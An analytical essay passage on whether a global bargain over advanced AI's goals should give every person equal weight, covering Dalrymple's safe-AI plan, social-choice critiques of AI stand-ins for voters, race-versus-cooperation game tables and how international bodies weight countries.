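Agents can do badly as a group even when each owner chooses sensibly. Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* describes two parties who each pick an agent to negotiate a contract. Both can choose a good but expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. Whatever the other chooses, the first party does best with the cheap model, and the second does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each then gets a payoff of 3.90. If both had used the better model without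 the tool, the first would have got 3.91 and the second 4.23.

If a mediator banned the tool, the parties would get 4.62 and 3.85. This would raise the total from 7.80 to 8.47 but leave the second party slightly worse off. To make the ban a Pareto improvement, the mediator would have to add a small payment from the first party to the second. These payoffs are invented, but Madmon and Tennenholtz also found that mediation can improve results in a case built from data on real language-model bargaining agents.

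Giving everyone the same elicitor and one central solver, as in the OAA, would avoid part of this contest. But people could still use better or worse assistants to prepare their answers, and a single operator would have far more power than anyone would have if agents were separate.

### What each substitute keeps

Social choice theory can show what a substitute loses, because it states precisely what a fair procedure should do. One common condition, anonymity, is that the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. Another is that nobody can gain by taking part under several names. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that uses such conditions to find cases where current methods of training AI on human feedback provably fail.

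Conitzer and colleagues also propose a procedure that would replace votes with predictions. Developers would train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an AI's answer. When someone asked the AI a question, it would generate several answers, simulate how a representative population would rate them, and return the winner. One advantage is that people would have less opportunity to lie about a particular question, because nobody would ask them about it.

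This procedure can satisfy anonymity and still treat people unequally. The final count gives each simulated voter the same weight, but if the model predicts rich people better than poor ones, a rich person's real opinion has more influence on the outcome. Whoever generates the simulated population also decides how many voters of each kind it contains, so they can add voters who don't correspond to real people more easily than someone could in an election.

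| Substitute | Average opinion | A view held by one person in 10,000 | One person's veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 1,000 | Within about 3 points | Usually missing | Lost |
| One delegate per state | Can be far off | Lost unless it dominates a state | Lost |
| 10,000 freely chosen delegates | Kept if people choose well | Can have one seat | Lost |
| An AI stand-in for each person | Better on familiar questions than on new ones | Often smoothed away | Kept on paper, but a model uses it |

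A veto held by an AI stand-in would be nearly useless. A unanimity rule works only if there are almost no false objections, and even the best stand-ins wrongly predicted about a quarter of people's survey answers. People themselves changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks.

### Has a predicted person been represented?

Suppose a future model could predict Ruth's answers perfectly. The solver would have the same numbers as if it had interviewed her and would choose the same policy. If the only purpose of the bargain is to find a policy that is good for everyone, she would lose nothing. Doctors reason similarly when they ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted. For an infant, or for someone whose government would punish an honest answer, a prediction may be the best anyone can do.

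But the patient's own answer replaces the relatives' guess once the patient wakes up, and Ruth can already answer for herself. If asked, she could hear the arguments, change her mind, refuse to answer or suggest a new policy. She could also notice if her answer went missing. Conitzer and colleagues worry that if developers learn to correct for people's inconsistencies, somebody might use the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. This would be much easier to hide if the person had never given an answer.

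The Pew Research Center expects that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but considers asking real people a core point of polling. The case for asking real people is stronger for a bargain, which is supposed to bind people who have agreed to it, than for a poll, which only describes opinion. A bank can't hold someone to a loan she never signed, even if a model correctly predicted that she would have signed it.

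Prediction also brings back the middleman that direct representation was meant to remove. If a company trains the model that predicts Ruth's answers, the company is standing in for her, even though she has a separate row in the solver's table. Her interests have been taken into account, perhaps very well, but she hasn't been represented. A stand-in could represent her if she had appointed it and could see the answers it gave for her, correct them before the decision and dismiss it. Someone would have to reach her first, so appointing a stand-in would save most of the interviewing time but little of the work of finding people who are offline or afraid to speak.

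## Is equal weight for every person politically naive?

It would be naive to expect the governments and companies that can build advanced AI to volunteer to give every person equal weight. They have more to lose from equal weight than anyone else, and they could build the AI without most of the people who would benefit from it. They might still agree if they were afraid enough of the race to build AI, or if they needed other people's cooperation. But the published arguments for a fair bargain mostly give rival powers a reason to be fair to each other, which is much less demanding than giving every person equal weight.

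### The critics' case

Kolly and Segerie criticised the OAA for relying on a political bargain instead of a technical account of the right goals. Still, they hoped that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that the AI critics would expose harmful wishes. They expected the negotiations to be difficult and weren't sure how robust the result would be.

They also expected the plan to require a large sacrifice from the major AI companies, which would have to stop building larger models for at least a year when human-level AI was very close. A later reviewer of their account doubted that this was politically feasible, even if all the technology worked. The reviewer also found it implausible that the approach could produce a provably safe robot factory, which seemed like the minimum for a useful AI. A government deciding whether to join would care about this too, since a share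 in a system that can't run a factory isn't worth much.

Nearly two years after the account appeared, one of the pair reviewed Dalrymple's plan again and called international coordination "an even bigger bottleneck than I thought", though for other plans too. The reviewer also regretted that nobody had published a toy version of the system in a video game. Without a small-scale demonstration, ministers are unlikely to share power through such a system.

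The harshest criticism of equal weight came from a commenter on *Moral Alignment*, a 2025 LessWrong essay that proposes aligning AI with the good of all sentient beings. In a discussion about who should have a share in coherent extrapolated volition, the commenter called equal weight "so implausible that it seems pointless to even discuss it" as a practical solution, and knew of no bargain that had ended that way. The commenter expected that in any real bargain, a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, would negotiate whatever division suited them, and that heads of state and employees of AI companies would get far too much weight.

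The sceptic added that most democracies don't give their own citizens equal weight. In the United States, for example, Wyoming and California each elect two senators, although California has about 67 times as many people. The argument was about CEV, but it applies just as well to the OAA or any other plan that would give eight billion people equal shares.

### An obvious place to meet

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended equal weight in that discussion on practical grounds. He argued that "each living human gets one vote" is a Schelling point, a solution that people would choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. With a more complicated proposal, he argued, people would fight over the details by racing to build the AI first. He considers any reasonable division so much better than a fight over world domination that he doesn't want to quibble about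 the weights.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument on his page about CEV. He would give shares to people but not to animals, to avoid a "slap-fight over who gets to rule the world". Another reader suggested that otherwise vegans might demand votes for animals, ancestor worshippers for the dead, and others for future people. If each group refused to join until it got its way, there would be no agreement, and the powerful would do as they liked.

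However, equal weight for everyone isn't the only obvious division. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* accepts that it is a natural choice but suggests Nobel Prize winners as another, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners. Few governments would agree to that, but they would find it much easier to agree on equal shares for the parties to the negotiation. If the United States and China split the decision equally, each American would have about four times the weight of each Chinese citizen, and the other 6.4 billion people would have none. Unlike Schelling's strangers, rival powers can also talk to each other, so they don't have to settle for the first solution that comes to mind.

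Agreeing that a rule is right also doesn't give anyone a reason to follow it. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* describes a game in which very different intelligent beings all try to give the same answer to a moral question. The players might settle on equal weight for every person. But they succeed just by matching each other's answers, whereas a head of state who acted on equal weight would lose power.

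Habryka's explanation for leaving out animals raises another problem. He says that a place in the bargain is "a question of power", because the bargain is meant to secure the cooperation of those who control AI. Nobody needs animals to cooperate, so they depend on the people who care about them. But nobody needs a farmer in Chad to cooperate in building an AI either, so by this reasoning she too would have to rely on the kindness of people with power. Habryka could answer that any line between her and the powerful would start an argument about where to draw it, while the line around humanity is easy to find. This is reasonable, but it will persuade the powerful only if they expect to lose more from the argument than they would gain by excluding her.

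He also argues that simple rules are easier to audit. Inspectors who want to check the AI's instructions can easily confirm that a solver gives everyone a weight of 1, but would have much more trouble checking eight billion negotiated weights. But a table of 193 weights, one for each member of the United Nations, would also be easy to check. And equal weights alone don't make a bargain equal, because a country could accept them and then gain an advantage by influencing the baseline, the elicitors or the list of policies.

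### Would AI weaken the case for democracy?

Habryka said that direct democracies exist and that one person, one vote is surprisingly close to how people already govern themselves. On that view, extending it to the whole world would be a fairly small step. Another reader replied that governments adopted democracy for economic reasons, not out of kindness. Countries that let their people work, trade and think freely became richer, which gave rulers a reason to share power. That reason would disappear if AI did most of the work.

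AI might remove a second reason for elites to share power, which is fear of revolution. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century largely because of this fear. The poor could have doubted a promise of future benefits, but the vote gave them a way to enforce it. A government with AI-controlled weapons and surveillance would have less to fear from its own citizens. If these arguments are right, ordinary people will have the most bargaining power while the economy still needs their labour and armies still need soldiers. An agreement on equal weight would therefore have to come before anyone has a system powerful enough to carry it out.

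Readers also disagreed about whether nuclear weapons set a precedent, since no country holds a referendum before firing them. Habryka answered that a nuclear decision may have to be made in minutes, while choosing an AI's goals is not similarly urgent. But another reader observed that countries don't hold referendums on their long-term nuclear strategy either, although they have had decades to do so. This suggests governments keep such decisions to themselves for reasons other than speed.

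### Two racers and a stag hunt

Dalrymple's main political argument is that decision-makers will join a coalition more readily if its results look better for everyone than those of a race. He also hoped fairness would make regulation easier to defend, since the public would get more from regulation than safety alone. He thought a joint programme would suit the plan better than a single secret project, because different AI companies are good at different parts of it.

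Dalrymple acknowledged that this argument works only if decision-makers believe that winning the race could still end in catastrophe, but he was more optimistic than some that they already did or soon would. There are good reasons to believe it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, gives the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and then fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A company that won the race with such a system would have no more influence over the future than the company that lost.

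Dalrymple's ARIA thesis models the argument as the two-player game described earlier, in which a ten-year safe route is worth about 0.66 to each player and winning with well-behaved mainstream AI is worth 1. Suppose that mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a fatal accident, and that the loser of a successful race gets 10 per cent of the winner's payoff. For simplicity, suppose also that the safe design never fails but always loses to a racing rival. The table shows the first player's expected payoff.

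| First player's choice | If the rival builds safely | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Build safely | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Race | 0.50 | 0.275 |

The first player does best by matching its rival, building safely if the rival does and racing if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either may run off after a hare. Cooperation is stable once both sides expect it. With these numbers, building safely is each side's best choice only if it thinks there is at least a 58 per cent chance that the other will too.

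The game depends on how long the safe route takes and how much value the safe systems produce in the meantime. In the next table, the first row shows how Dalrymple thought people saw the safe route in 2024, and the second is an intermediate case. The third shows how he hoped people would see it after a successful programme, and the fourth is his estimate of what would then be true.

| Years needed | Value in the meantime, compared with unrestricted AI | Value of cooperating | Type of game | Confidence needed in the rival |
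|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 per cent | 0.23 | Deadlock: both prefer to race | None is enough |
| 20 | 3 per cent | 0.37 | Prisoner's dilemma: both gain from cooperating, but each gains more by cheating | None is enough |
| 13 | 6 per cent | 0.54 | Stag hunt | 85 per cent |
| 10 | 17 per cent | 0.66 | Stag hunt | 58 per cent |

So even if ARIA had changed people's minds as much as Dalrymple hoped, each side would still have needed to be 85 per cent sure of the other. Powers that distrust each other are unlikely to be that confident. Dalrymple wanted the tools for writing models and checking proofs to be open to everyone, partly so that rivals could verify that each other's AI systems complied with international rules. That would help with systems a rival admits to having, but wouldn't reveal any it was training in secret.

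The result also depends heavily on how likely the players think an accident is and how patient they are. If they put the chance of an accident at 30 per cent, racing against a safe rival would be worth 0.7, which is more than the 0.66 from cooperating. Dalrymple discounts future income by 5.33 per cent a year, based on an American interest rate. An investor who wanted a return of 20 per cent would value the ten-year safe route at only 0.30 and would again have a reason to cheat. A government might be more patient, but few politicians expect to still be in office in ten years.

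The game gives the players a reason to treat each other fairly. Together they get about 1.33 from cooperating, and each needs more than 0.5 to prefer cooperating to racing against a safe rival. Both would therefore accept a 60–40 split, but not a 70–30 one. But the model covers fairness only between the players, so it can't support equal weight for individuals.

### What a powerful party could get alone

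In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is the best it can do without an agreement. A company that can build its own advanced AI has a much better outside option than a villager, who can only hope that whoever wins is kind. The random-dictator baseline treats both as if they had the same one-in-eight-billion chance of making the decision. Dalrymple's restriction on the dictator doesn't fix this, because it compares each policy with a world that has no superintelligence, where the leading company would have lost its lead. The company's directors would instead compare the bargain with going ahead on their own.

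Suppose two companies are racing to control the future. Each has a 25 per cent chance of winning, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nobody with anything. If each company values a share of the future in proportion to the share's size, its chance of winning is worth as much to it as a guaranteed quarter of the future. Under equal weight, a company with 5,000 owners and employees would get about 0.00006 per cent of the future, so it would give up almost everything it could expect from racing.

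The Nash solution would give the companies more if it measured gains from these real alternatives. Suppose each company counts as one party and everyone else takes part as an individual. Each company first keeps the quarter of the future that it could expect from racing. The agreement saves the remaining half by preventing a catastrophe, and the Nash solution divides that half equally among all the parties. Since there are eight billion individuals and only two companies, almost all of it goes to the public. If the chance of catastrophe were 90 per cent, the public would get about 90 per cent of the future.

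That would be a very good deal for people with no power, but it assumes the agreement needs their consent. The two companies could end the race without them and take half the future each. The villager gets a share only if the companies have to bargain with her, or if somebody they have to bargain with insists on including her. This is the best argument for calling equal weight naive, and a better formula for the solver wouldn't resolve it.

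### What might make it accept

Most people wouldn't enjoy a future billions of times more just because they owned billions of times as much of it. Suppose an executive rates catastrophe at 0, losing to the other company at 50, an ordinary life in a safe and prosperous world at 90, and ruling that world at 100. With a 25% chance of winning the race and a 25% chance of losing it, racing is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 37.5. Equal weight is worth 90 if it prevents the race, so this executive would easily choose it.

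But the people in charge of AI projects may be unusually ambitious. Someone who wants to spread a particular religion or civilisation across the galaxy might value half the galaxy at half as much as the whole, and one person's equal share at nothing. Leaders of states also worry about rivals, so a president who would be content with an ordinary life might still refuse an agreement that seemed to put the country at a rival's mercy.

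Uncertainty about who will win can also make companies more willing to share. Two evenly matched companies may both want insurance against losing, while a company with a five-year lead has little reason to want it. This is another reason to negotiate early. But such insurance covers only those who might otherwise win, so it gives the leading companies a reason to share with each other before it gives them one to share with the public.

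Powerful parties may also need things that others control. An AI company needs chips, electricity, skilled staff and permission to operate. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could demand a place in the negotiations despite having only 18 million people. Engineers could refuse to work on a system that served only their employer. But this kind of power is also very unequal. A coalition of engineers, chipmakers and electricity suppliers could win better terms for itself and still ignore the people of Chad.

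A higher authority can sometimes force the powerful to accept equal weight. In the early 1960s, one California state senator represented about 6 million people in Los Angeles County, while another represented about 14,000 people in three rural counties. The senators from small districts had no reason to give up their advantage. In 1964 the US Supreme Court ruled that both chambers of a state legislature must have districts with roughly equal populations. The states had to comply, but no court has that kind of power over the United States and China.

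A compromise might be easier to reach. For example, the powerful parties could negotiate half of the total weight among themselves and leave the other half for everyone to share equally. Each person would still have at least one sixteen-billionth of the total. The specification could also give everybody the same protection from violence, whatever their weight. Habryka's willingness to accept any reasonable division suggests that he might take such a deal. But once the parties treat the weights as negotiable, there is no obvious place to stop, and a company that had won half could next ask for 60 per cent.

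### How international bodies count people

No major treaty organisation gives every individual equal weight. In the United Nations General Assembly, each country has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The International Monetary Fund bases votes mainly on the size of each country's economy. Its most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block them alone.

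The European Union comes closest to counting people equally. Most laws need the support of 55 per cent of the governments in the EU's Council, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Each person counts equally toward the population threshold, although governments decide how to vote. In the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, Malta has about nine times as many seats per person as Germany. The EU's members already share courts and a market, and any of them can leave. A worldwide bargain over AI might have none of these advantages.

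Efforts to agree on rules for advanced AI have also involved governments and companies much more than individuals. In 2025, about 1,000 participants contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but independent experts wrote it. Each developer decided whether to sign, and Meta refused. The UN's dialogue on AI governance had no place for people who represented only themselves.

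Even ARIA's plans for international cooperation started with a small part of the world. For joint workshops and research visits, Dalrymple's thesis gives priority to countries whose citizens don't need a British security clearance to study sensitive technologies. These include the United States, Japan and the EU members, but not China or India. This is a sensible way to begin a research programme with security risks, but the first people to shape the technology would come from countries with about an eighth of the world's population.

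The sceptic in the LessWrong discussion guessed that outsiders would hear about the decisive negotiations only after they had ended. Another reader replied that AI companies are already deciding which values to give their models, probably by the same process they will use for the most powerful ones. On that view, the public can still influence the outcome by criticising what companies do now, though criticism gives people less influence than a guaranteed share would.

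Equal weight could still find some powerful supporters, because it would suit countries with large populations.

| Rule | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per country, as in the UN General Assembly | 0.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Votes in the International Monetary Fund | 16.5 per cent | 6.1 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Equal weight for every person | 4 per cent | 17 per cent | 18 per cent |

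India would have about seven times as much influence under equal weight as it has in the IMF, and even the United States would do better than under the General Assembly's rule. Populous countries could therefore support equal weight out of self-interest. But the United States would probably resist a rule that gave China four times its weight. Governments that supported the rule might also expect to control their citizens' shares themselves, in which case people would count equally without being directly represented.
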